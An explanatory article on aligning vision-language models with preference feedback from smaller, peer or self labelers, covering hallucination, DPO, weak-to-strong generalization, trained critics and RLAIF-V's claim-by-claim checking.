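# Feedback from Smaller or Peer Models for Aligning Large Multimodal Models

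## What is feedback from a smaller or peer model, and why is it used?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It can be used to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and steer software agents. After the first training on large collections of images and text, developers often train the model further on feedback. A person or model, called the labeler, compares several answers to the same question, and training then makes the better answers more probable. The model being trained is called the student. In early work, the labeler was usually a person or a proprietary model much more capable than the student. In feedback from a smaller or peer model, the labeler is a model no more capable than the student, and in the extreme case it is the student itself.

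So far, developers have used this feedback mainly to reduce hallucination, meaning statements in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support. A labeler that shares the student's weaknesses may not be able to correct the student, and whether it can depends largely on where the false statements come from.

### How a vision-language model works

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each summarising one patch. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format a language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the user's text as one sequence and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that has this structure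 in its simplest form. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, its connector is a single trainable matrix, and its language model is Vicuna.

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two stages in which training typically runs. In the first, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, on image-text pairs from the web. In the second, called instruction tuning, the model learns to answer requests about images.

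Alibaba's Qwen3-VL still consists of an encoder, a two-layer connector and a language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Counting Circuits* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version with an encoder of 400 million parameters, a twentieth of the size of the language model. Some recent systems, including Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, have no encoder and pass image patches almost directly into the language model, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026). In a controlled comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a model without an encoder did worse on visual understanding than one with an encoder, even after the researchers enlarged its language model by the encoder's parameter count.

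### Why it hallucinates

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a refrigerator, a red banana on the table and a man in the doorway. The model writes, "A man sits at a table with a yellow banana on it, next to a microwave." This caption contains one hallucination of each type that Bai and colleagues distinguish. The microwave is a category error because there isn't one in the photograph, the banana's color is an attribute error, and the man's position at the table is a relation error. The caption also omits the refrigerator, but research on hallucination mostly ignores omissions because human judges mind them less than false statements.

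The microwave and yellow banana errors have different causes. Refrigerators and microwaves appear together in so many training images that one makes the other probable. Bananas are yellow in nearly all the text that the language model learned from, and that association can outweigh the encoder's signal, especially because the language model is so much larger. Bai and colleagues also list noisy web captions and a weak encoder or connector among the causes. Instruction data also contain few questions whose right answer is "no", so models lean towards "yes". A labeler with this bias will let false claims pass.

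Answer length also plays a part. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared a model's predictions with and without the image as the answer grew. The predictions depended less on the image as the answer went on, and hallucinations came in clusters. Models that write out their reasoning first may rely on the image even less. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that they attend less to the image than the base models they derive from.

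Yet a model can make a false statement even when the visual evidence has reached it. *FADE* (2026) measured how much different parts of a network pushed towards the correct answer in 40 correct and 10 wrong predictions. The attention layers, which collect information from the image, pushed towards it in both groups (+1.2 and +0.8). Feed-forward layers 16 to 22, where the paper locates the language habits, pushed towards it in the correct predictions (+8.4) and away from it in the wrong ones (−3.5). Ten errors is a small sample, but *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a model can give the image substantial attention and still drift to a wrong answer, with the right one appearing briefly in an intermediate layer. If so, a model may hold visual evidence that contradicts its own caption, and a different question might bring that evidence out. This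 is one reason to think that a labeler of equal ability could be useful.

Newer models make fewer of these errors but still make them. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested co-occurrence by editing one object out of a common pair, such as the wheels beneath a skateboard, and asking about the missing object. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, from the 2024 generation, answered 29.3% of the questions correctly, while the newer Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested only open models, so the strongest proprietary systems may do better.

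Later sections rely on five measures of hallucination:

- CHAIR compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects annotated in the image, and gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of sentences that contain at least one such object.
- Object HalBench does much the same for detailed descriptions, with one rate per response and one per object mentioned.
- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, including objects that are common, or that often accompany the ones present, but are absent.
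- AMBER covers objects, attributes and relations in more than 15,000 samples, with both captions and yes-or-no questions, and needs no language model as grader.
- MMHal-Bench has 96 image-question pairs, and GPT-4 grades each answer for hallucination and informativeness.

Zhou and colleagues already call POPE and AMBER increasingly saturated, and the other measures have flaws of their own.

### From a comparison to a trained model

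Most of the feedback discussed here consists of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. In the kitchen example, one answer might mention a red banana and the other a yellow one.

The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers fit the reward model to the labeler's choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the student to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

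Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, dispenses with the separate reward model. It trains the student on the pairs directly. Write $d(y)$ for the change that training has made to the log-probability of an answer $y$:

$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss to be minimised is then

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

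Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to an answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before this training. A positive $d(y)$ means training has made the answer more probable, and a negative $d(y)$ means training has made it less probable. The number $\beta$ controls how far the student may move from the reference model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs.

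At the start of training, the student is identical to the reference model, so $d$ is zero for both answers and the loss for every pair is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the red-banana answer by 2 and lowers that of the yellow one by 3, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The term inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update gives more weight to pairs the student still ranks incorrectly than to pairs it already ranks correctly.

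Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) explains that for a vision-language model, $x$ contains the image as well as the prompt. The rest of DPO stays the same. The loss does not depend on whether the labeler was right, so if the labeler wrongly marks the yellow banana as better, the loss still pushes the student towards yellow.

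### Four kinds of labeler

Labelers fall into four types, based on how they compare with the student. A stronger labeler makes clearly fewer errors on the task than the student. A peer is a different model of about the same ability. In self-feedback, the student or a copy of it judges the student's answers. A smaller labeler has fewer parameters than the student and, in most experiments, is also weaker.

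Parameter count is a poor guide to ability, especially across generations of models. Qwen3VL-4B scored 54.0 overall on ReactBench, and Qwen2.5VL-72B, which has eighteen times as many parameters, scored 54.2. By that measure, the two models would be peers. Here, "smaller" and "larger" therefore refer to parameter count, and "weaker", "stronger" and "peer" refer to ability.

A model can also be better than another at one task and worse at a different one. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training on feedback from open models, compares the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM with the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. OmniLMM did better at answering AMBER's short questions, with 86.5% correct against 81.4%. LLaVA-NeXT did better at writing the long descriptions in Object HalBench, where it hallucinated in 12.6% of its responses against OmniLMM's 19.4%. Which model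 is the stronger labeler therefore depends on which of these tasks the labeling resembles.

Descriptions such as "peer" need checking for the same reason. Yu and colleagues present their work as a move from superior teachers to "peers exhibiting comparable or equal capabilities". In one of their two main experiments, however, LLaVA-NeXT 34B labeled answers for LLaVA 1.5 7B, a smaller and weaker model that hallucinated in 54.5% of its Object HalBench responses. An additional test used what they call a smaller labeler, OmniLMM 12B, which is smaller than LLaVA-NeXT but still larger than the 7-billion-parameter student. In their other main experiment, OmniLMM judged its own answers, which is self-feedback in the strict sense.

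### Why developers use such labelers

Human labels are expensive. Nguyen and colleagues cite a preference dataset that took 58 annotators and domain experts two months of intensive work. Student models also change during training, so comparisons between their older answers gradually become less relevant, and having people label new answers each time is expensive.

A strong proprietary model can give feedback faster than an annotation team, but its owner charges for access. Yu and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that such feedback mostly transfers the proprietary model's ability to the student. It can close the gap between the two models, but developers learn little from it about how to improve a model without a better one to copy. This matters most to the developer of the most capable model, who has no stronger model to provide feedback. The only automatic sources are then the model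 itself, its peers and weaker models, though people can also give feedback as long as they can judge the answers.

Researchers moved gradually from human feedback toward feedback from smaller or peer models. In 2023, LLaVA-RLHF used human preferences to reduce hallucination in a vision-language model, and RLHF-V then used human corrections of individual passages. Silkie replaced the human annotators with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model. In 2024, Yu and colleagues used open models as labelers and had them judge each answer one claim at a time. The 2025 overview by Nguyen and colleagues lists a project in which InternVL2 models ranked the answers used to train InternVL2 students of 8 and 76 billion parameters.

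### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied whether a text model can outperform the weaker model that labeled its training data. They were concerned with how people will supervise future systems whose work they can no longer check, such as a million lines of complicated code. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model outperforms the small one that supervised it.

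Burns and colleagues measure its extent by the performance gap recovered (PGR). In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

where "weak" is the supervisor's performance, "weak-to-strong" that of the student after training on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" that of the same student after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15 divided by 30, or 0.5. A student that merely matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative value. The measure requires correct labels for the ceiling. A study that compares a student only with its earlier self cannot report it.

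The results varied by task. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, and close to 80% after the researchers added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On reward modeling, where the student predicts which of two answers people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%.

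Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the large model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only need to bring it out. The risk is that the large model, or student, also learns the errors of the weak model supervising it. Their students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, identifies the quality of the weak model and the training objective as the main limits, and also advises against training the student for too long.

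It is unclear how far this carries over to images. The knowledge would have to be visual, and the encoder may never have extracted it. The training signal also differs, because Burns and colleagues trained students to reproduce a supervisor's labels, whereas a vision-language student under DPO usually learns from a labeler's preferences between its own answers. The labeler has to recognise, more often than not, which of two descriptions contains fewer errors, but it need not be able to write a good one itself.

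## How is a model's judgement turned into training data?

Developers choose images and prompts, sample several answers to each, and have a judge (a model that scores or compares answers) rate them. They use the ratings to form preference pairs, train the student on those pairs, and usually repeat the process with the updated student. Methods differ mainly in where the answers come from and what kind of model judges them.

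### Choosing the prompts

The choice of prompts limits what a student model can learn from the feedback. For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected about 82,000 prompts on 67,000 images, including everyday photographs, documents and medical images. Some of the prompts were designed to provoke unsafe answers. When they trained a student on the whole set, its safety scores barely changed because so few of the prompts concerned safety. Training on the safety prompts alone raised the average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19.

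The amount of data also mattered. Training on less than a fifth of the data hardly changed the student's results. As the data increased from a fifth to the full set, the student's score on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, rose from 45.1 to 49.9. Yu and colleagues, who had the narrower aim of reducing hallucination, used only 4,000 prompts in each of four rounds.

### Why the answers should come from one model

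An obvious way to get both good and bad answers is to ask several models. Li and colleagues drew on a pool of 12, with at least four answering each prompt. But the models' answers differ in length, layout and wording as well as in accuracy. Suppose a strong model mentions the red banana in a long, polished paragraph and a weak model mentions a yellow one in a short sentence. DPO makes the first answer more probable relative to the second, and the student can achieve that by writing long, polished paragraphs instead of getting the color right, because the loss doesn't separate the two.

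In one comparison, Li and colleagues ignored the ratings and always marked GPT-4V's answer as the better one. The student's perception score on MME, a test that requires answers in a set format, fell from 1439 to 1210 because the student had learned to answer in detail. When they used the ratings instead, with answers from the same pool, the score rose to 1540.

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling every answer from the same model with the same image, prompt and sampling settings, changing only the random seed. The answers are then similar in style and differ mostly in what they claim. To test this approach, they replaced the preferred answers in their pairs with human-written ones. The human answers were more accurate, yet the student trained on them hallucinated in 25.7% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 10.1% for the student trained on sampled answers. Yu and colleagues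 suspect that the student learned superficial patterns in the human text. But the human answers differed in more than style, because the student would rarely have produced them itself, and either difference could explain the result.

Answers from one model can still differ in length, so Yu and colleagues discard pairs with a very short preferred answer until the average difference across the dataset is less than one word. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, measured several preference datasets and found that the two answers in a typical pair from Yu and colleagues' data differ by 15 tokens. The dataset average is much smaller because the differences almost exactly cancel. The preferred answer is longer in 45% of the pairs, by 17 tokens on average, and the rejected answer is longer in the other 55%, by 14 tokens. The student therefore gains little from simply writing more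 or less, but Wadhawan and colleagues think that differences of this size within pairs could still let it exploit style and length.

The two answers in a pair can also be too similar. SIMA, a method in which a model compares its own answers, pairs the answer produced by always taking the most probable token with a randomly sampled one. Wadhawan and colleagues found that the two answers were identical in 20% of SIMA's pairs. The student learns nothing from these pairs, because both answers always have the same probability. In their training runs on SIMA's data, the student ranked only about half of the pairs correctly, about as well as guessing.

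Their own solution uses no judge. They take a correct answer and have a text model change one detail, for example by turning four planes into six, so they know which answer is wrong. The two answers in a pair differ in length by only three tokens on average. Training on 30,000 such pairs improved LLaVA-1.5 models by an average of 6.5% across ten benchmarks, but improved the newer Qwen2.5-VL models by only 1.5%. The method needs a supply of correct answers, and it teaches the student to avoid mistakes the text model invented, which may not be the ones the student tends to make.

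### Why developers collect new answers each round

Answers sampled from the current student are called on-policy data. One argument for them is that models make different mistakes. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between LLaVA 1.5 7B's scores on the eight question types of MMHal-Bench and those of two older models, LLaVA 1.0 (−0.08) and Muffin (−0.09). The two older models generated about two thirds of the answers in RLHF-V, the human-corrected dataset, and they think this is why the dataset helped LLaVA 1.5 so little.

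Eight question types are a small sample for a correlation, and training on another model's answers sometimes works well. Pairs made from OmniLMM's answers reduced hallucination in four other models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B. OmniLMM's scores correlated strongly with LLaVA 1.5's (0.81), so another model's answers may be useful when the two models make similar mistakes.

New answers can also include errors the student has picked up since the older data were collected. In each of four rounds, Yu and colleagues sampled answers from the latest version of the student, had them judged and trained it on the new pairs. For their 7-billion-parameter student, collecting the data took 48 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, while training took six hours. Most of the computing therefore goes into writing and judging answers, which is a practical reason to want a small judge. It is less clear how much the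 repeated rounds contribute, since the main results reflect all parts of the method together.

### Prompting a strong model to judge

The simplest judge is a capable general model with written instructions. *Silkie* (2023) introduced the first version of the VLFeedback data, with GPT-4V as the judge. GPT-4V received the image, the prompt and four answers in a single request. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gave reasons. Each request cost about $0.004, roughly 1/45 of what human annotation would have cost.

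Li and colleagues averaged the three ratings, marked the answer with the higher average as preferred and dropped ties, which left almost 400,000 pairs. In a check on 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, exactly as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

In holistic judging, the judge assesses a whole answer in one step. Li and colleagues had GPT-4V rate each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, then averaged the three ratings. This means that a more helpful answer can beat a more faithful one. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, and beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4. The helpfulness and faithfulness ratings may also not have been independent. Their distributions were nearly the same, and Li and colleagues suggest that how helpful an answer seemed influenced GPT-4V's view of its faithfulness.

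Even so, training on this feedback reduced hallucination. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the trained student, also named Silkie, hallucinated in 27.1% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat, the 2023 model it started from. Yu and colleagues got much worse results when they asked an open model for overall scores, so they had it check individual claims instead.

### Training a critic

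Another option is to train an open model to judge. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on 113,000 examples of judging. About 73,000 contain a single answer, with a score and a justification by GPT-4o. The other 40,000 contain two answers and a verdict that one is better or that they are equally good. Most of the verdicts come from GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback and the rest from human preferences and corrections, while GPT-4o wrote the reasons. The resulting critic runs without a proprietary model, but much of its training data comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4V.

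To produce training data, the student writes five answers to each prompt. The critic compares every pair in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons. Let $a_{ij}$ be the score that answer $j$ receives when answer $i$ comes first and serves as the reference. The total for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The first sum is the total of the scores that answer $i$ received against the other four, and the second is the total of the scores those four received against it. Using both orders cancels any constant preference for a position. If the critic always gives the second answer an extra half point, both sums rise by two points and the answer's overall score stays the same. The answers with the highest and lowest overall scores form the preference pair, and the other three are discarded. Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds, each time having the student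 write new answers and training it for one pass on the resulting pairs.

The critic's quality was measured by its agreement with GPT-4o on seven benchmarks and with people on an eighth, MLLM-as-a-Judge. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human choices between two answers (no ties) |
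|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained as a judge | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, untrained as a judge | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.6% |

By the first measure, the small critic is nearly as good as the large one. But GPT-4o supplied many of the training labels, and the seven benchmarks use the same judging instructions as the training data, so this measure mostly reflects how well the critics imitate GPT-4o. Both critics agree less with people, and the gap between them is wider (0.314 for the small critic and 0.393 for the large one). In choosing between two answers, critic training helped the small model far more than the large one, which was already almost as good without it.

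Better agreement made only a small difference to the student. With LLaVA-OneVision-7B as the student, feedback from the 7-billion-parameter critic raised the MMHal-Bench score from 3.19 to 3.91. Feedback from the same model without critic training raised it to 3.79, about five sixths of that gain. A reward model trained on human preferences did slightly better than either, at 4.01. The differences between the three judges are much smaller than the improvement over the starting score, and on a benchmark as small as MMHal-Bench they may be noise.

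The judge's criteria also seem to matter. Xiong and colleagues compared methods on LLaVA 1.5 7B. Training on their critic's feedback raised the student's score on WildVision, a test of general visual chat, from 20.4 to 29.2, but its MMHal-Bench score only from 1.94 to 2.07. Yu and colleagues' method, whose judge looks only for false claims, raised the MMHal-Bench score to 3.04 but lowered the WildVision score slightly, to 19.2, and the MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 26.7. The comparison is not controlled, because Yu and colleagues used more than three times as many prompts.

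### Critics and reward models of 2025

Training a critic on a stronger model's verdicts also teaches it that model's mistakes. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, tried to filter out these mistakes with five text-only reward models. GPT-4o first chose the better of two answers. The reward models then voted on the same pair after reading a caption of the image by Qwen2-VL-72B. If at least four agreed with GPT-4o, the verdict went directly into the critic's training data. For the doubtful cases, the partly trained critic wrote several verdicts. Dai and colleagues corrected the label where at least four reward models had contradicted GPT-4o, and trained the critic on preference pairs of good and bad verdicts.

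Dai and colleagues tested their critic on VL-RewardBench, where the judge has to choose the better of two answers. Training made a large difference among three judges built on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. On the pairs that test for hallucination, the untrained model chose correctly 20.1% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA-Critic-7B reached 47.7%, and Dai and colleagues' critic reached 67.9%. IXC-2.5-Reward, another reward model from 2025, scored 62.5%, and GPT-4o scored 67.6%.

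A 7-billion-parameter critic can thus match GPT-4o on this benchmark, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer among the strongest models. The critic's feedback takes little compute to produce, but its training data depended on GPT-4o, five text reward models and a 72-billion-parameter captioner. This result is therefore not evidence that a small model can learn to judge without stronger ones.

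### CLIP and object detectors as labelers

Some labelers, such as CLIP, cannot generate text. CLIP has an image encoder, which LLaVA also uses, and a text encoder. They turn a picture and a sentence into one vector each, and the similarity of the two vectors indicates how well the sentence fits the picture. CLIP-DPO derives its preferences from this similarity. A related method, CSR, has the student build its answers sentence by sentence and uses CLIP's similarity to correct the student's own scores.

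In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, CSR raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, another test of visual chat, from 63.4 to 71.1, but its MMHal-Bench score barely changed (1.94 to 1.96). CSR's pairs are also less balanced in length than Yu and colleagues' data. Wadhawan and colleagues found that the rejected answer is about nine tokens longer on average, so a student can partly satisfy the training signal by writing shorter answers.

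SENTINEL checks the sentences of an answer using object detectors, which identify and locate objects in an image. If a sentence mentions a microwave and the detector finds none, the sentence is probably false. This check does not depend on a language model's learned associations, such as the one between kitchens and microwaves, but detectors also make errors and may miss small or partly hidden objects.

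### What each judge can see

The kitchen caption had three errors: the microwave, the yellow banana and the man sitting at the table. A detector that reports only objects and their positions can catch the microwave, but it doesn't report the banana's color or whether the man in the doorway is sitting. CLIP takes all three errors as input but gives the whole caption a single score, which one wrong detail in a long description may hardly affect. A text-only judge can use only what a separate caption of the image mentions. If that caption also says "yellow banana", the judge will prefer the wrong answer.

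A vision-language judge can in principle check all three, but its performance varies with the kind of image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with people on 77.1% of the pairs about photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, but on only 48.8% of those about charts. GPT-4o did little better on charts, at 51.3%. The test set-up may partly explain these low chart scores, since MLLM-as-a-Judge originally reported 84.9% for GPT-4V on charts, but Xiong and colleagues got 49.5% when they repeated the test.

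Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VILBENCH*, found a similar weakness in problems that depend on careful looking. They had GPT-4o write several solutions to each problem in MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and used seven vision-language models to pick the best one. Compared with GPT-4o's single default answer, the judges' choices raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 62.2% when most of the information was in the text, but lowered it from 51.0% to 49.0% when most was in the diagram. Judges that scored each reasoning step instead of the whole solution showed the same pattern.

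Tu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 73,600 scored reasoning steps. On their own benchmark, the solutions it picked were correct 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 30.2% before this training.

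## Why does checking one claim at a time help a weak judge?

A judge that scores a whole caption has to find every factual statement in it, compare each one with the image and combine the results into one score. Yu and colleagues ask their labelers, open models from 2023 and 2024, only to make the comparison. A text model finds the statements, the labeler answers a yes-or-no question about each, and a simple count combines the answers.

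### From two captions to a preference pair

Their method, RLAIF-V, labels answers in five steps:

1. A language model that cannot see the image splits the answer into claims. Its instructions are to extract the facts, rewrite each as a sentence that makes sense by itself, and leave out opinions and subjective statements.
2. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
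3. The labeler receives the image and one question. Yu and colleagues record the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its reply.
4. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
5. Of two answers to the same prompt, the one with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred answer. If the numbers are equal, the two answers do not form a pair.

Write $C(y)$ for the set of claims in an answer $y$, and $p_{\text{yes}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{no}}(c)$ for the labeler's two probabilities for a claim $c$. The score of the answer is then

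$$S(y) = -\,\big|\{\,c \in C(y) : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\}\big|$$

To save training time, Yu and colleagues keep at most two randomly chosen pairs per prompt, which they found costs little performance.

Take the photograph of the kitchen again, with a refrigerator, a red banana on the table and a man in the doorway. The student's first caption is "A man sits at a table with a yellow banana on it, next to a microwave." The labeler might respond to its claims as follows (the probabilities are invented):

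| Question | Correct reply | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a man? | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | accepted |
| Is the man sitting at a table? | no | 0.38 | 0.59 | rejected |
| Is there a banana on the table? | yes | 0.95 | 0.04 | accepted |
| Is the banana yellow? | no | 0.71 | 0.27 | accepted |
| Is there a microwave next to the table? | no | 0.22 | 0.75 | rejected |

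This caption scores −2. The second caption is "A man stands in a kitchen doorway, and there is a yellow banana on the table." The labeler accepts all of its claims, so it scores 0 and becomes the preferred answer. This is the right choice because the second caption has one false claim and the first has three. The labeler wrongly accepts the yellow banana in both captions, so the mistake does not affect the comparison. The student learns nothing about the banana's color from this pair, and it never will from a labeler that cannot detect that the claim is false.

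RLAIF-V splits the answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which Yu and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples generated by the 70-billion-parameter version. RLAIF-V therefore uses a model much larger than the student. But the larger model handles only text, so it cannot provide the labeler with information about the image.

### How much claim checking improved the feedback

To measure the benefit, Yu and colleagues replaced claim checking with holistic scoring and left the rest of the method unchanged. The student was LLaVA 1.5 7B and the labeler was LLaVA-NeXT 34B.

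| Feedback | Human agreement with the preference pairs | Student's responses with hallucinated objects (Object HalBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% |
| Holistic scoring | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Claim checking | 96.7% | 20.6% |

Holistic feedback barely changed the student's performance, while claim checking cut the number of responses with hallucinated objects by more than half. Claim checking also did better with two smaller labelers in an earlier version of the paper. Holistic feedback from those labelers lowered the student's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 73.5% to 54.5% with one and 57.5% with the other.

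The agreement figures need more caution because Yu and colleagues don't report a sample size. The figures of 96.7% and 66.7% would match 29 and 20 out of 30 pairs. If each method was tested on 30 pairs, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, but the true agreement for claim checking could be anywhere from about 83% to nearly 100%.

Ties also counted as agreement. The labeler's scores always differ within a pair, so a tie presumably means people saw no difference between the answers. A labeler that chose at random would still get credit for these pairs. The earlier version of the paper reports a "pairwise accuracy" of only 70.0% for claim checking, while the later version reports 96.7% agreement. The student results are identical in both versions, so the pairs were probably the same, and the two measures must define a correct pair differently. The 96.7% is therefore better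 read as the share of pairs in which people did not object to the labeler's choice than as the share in which the labeler found a clearly better answer.

### Why a single question is easier

Jing and Du (2024), who use a similar check in *FGAIF*, argue that a labeler is less likely to hallucinate when it only has to give a short verdict. This fits the finding that a model's predictions depend less on the image as its answer gets longer, since a one-word reply ends before that can happen. The argument also relies on a generation-verification gap, meaning that a model is more accurate at checking a statement than at producing a correct one.

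A single question also directs the labeler to one detail. To judge the whole kitchen caption, it would first have to identify the microwave as something to check. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of statements in a full answer, and the way the text is organised, make the false parts harder to recognise.

But their comparison changed the scoring as well as the number of statements per question. Under Yu and colleagues' holistic instructions, the labeler gives each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 3. An answer earns one point if all the objects it mentions are in the image, one if their attributes and positions are right, and one if the relations between them are right. An answer with one wrong color and an answer with five wrong colors therefore both lose one point. Even a labeler with perfect vision could not rank them by this score, but a count of false claims could. The labeler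 also gave each answer a separate score for helpfulness, which claim checking does not measure. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a finer scale and a narrower criterion.

Checking one claim at a time may also help newer judges less. In the critic experiments of late 2024, LLaVA-OneVision-72B judged whole answers and agreed with people's choices almost as often as GPT-4o did, even though it had not been trained as a judge.

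### How counting copes with the labeler's mistakes

A labeler can often pick the better of two answers even if it misjudges many individual claims. Suppose two answers make ten claims each, and one answer has one false claim while the other has three. If the labeler rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject an average of 1.6 claims in the better answer and 2.8 in the worse one.

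The better answer then has fewer rejections about 69% of the time, and the two tie 19% of the time. Ties do not become training data, so about 85% of the remaining pairs have the right label.

Discarding ties is especially useful when the labeler tends to answer "yes", as many vision-language models do. Suppose it rejects only 40% of false claims and 2% of true ones. Ties rise to 29%, because the labeler often finds nothing wrong with either answer. The worse answer still wins about 13% of the time, the same as before, and 82% of the remaining pairs have the right label. In this example, the bias mostly reduces the amount of training data and has little effect on label quality.

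Both calculations assume that the labeler's mistakes are independent, and checking more claims helps only to the extent that they are. Suppose the three false claims all describe objects that often appear in kitchens, and the labeler rejects all three 70% of the time and accepts all three otherwise. If it still rejects true claims 10% of the time, the share of correct labels among the remaining pairs falls from 85% to about 77%.

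### Counting rejections or taking their share

Yu and colleagues also tried dividing the number of rejected claims by the total number of claims, so that long answers would not be at a disadvantage, but this gave worse feedback than counting rejected claims. Human agreement with the pairs fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the student hallucinated in 27.1% of its Object HalBench responses, compared with 13.3% with counting. On MHumanEval, a set of 146 prompts drawn from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, people found hallucinations in 53.4% of the student's answers, compared with 41.8%.

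The agreement figures again match a sample of 30 pairs (25 and 29 correct), so few that the gap could easily be due to chance. The results for the trained students are stronger evidence that counting works better.

One likely reason is that an answer can reduce its share of false claims by adding obvious true ones. An answer with three false claims out of twenty (15%) ranks above one with two out of ten (20%), despite having more false claims. Counting false claims reverses that ranking. Counting also fits Object HalBench better, because the benchmark's response-level rate depends on whether a response contains any false object, regardless of how many true ones it contains.

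Counting rejected claims has the opposite bias because it penalizes answers that make more claims. If the labeler wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, an answer with ten more true claims gets one more rejection on average, so it looks worse than a less informative answer. This is one reason Yu and colleagues need to balance the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

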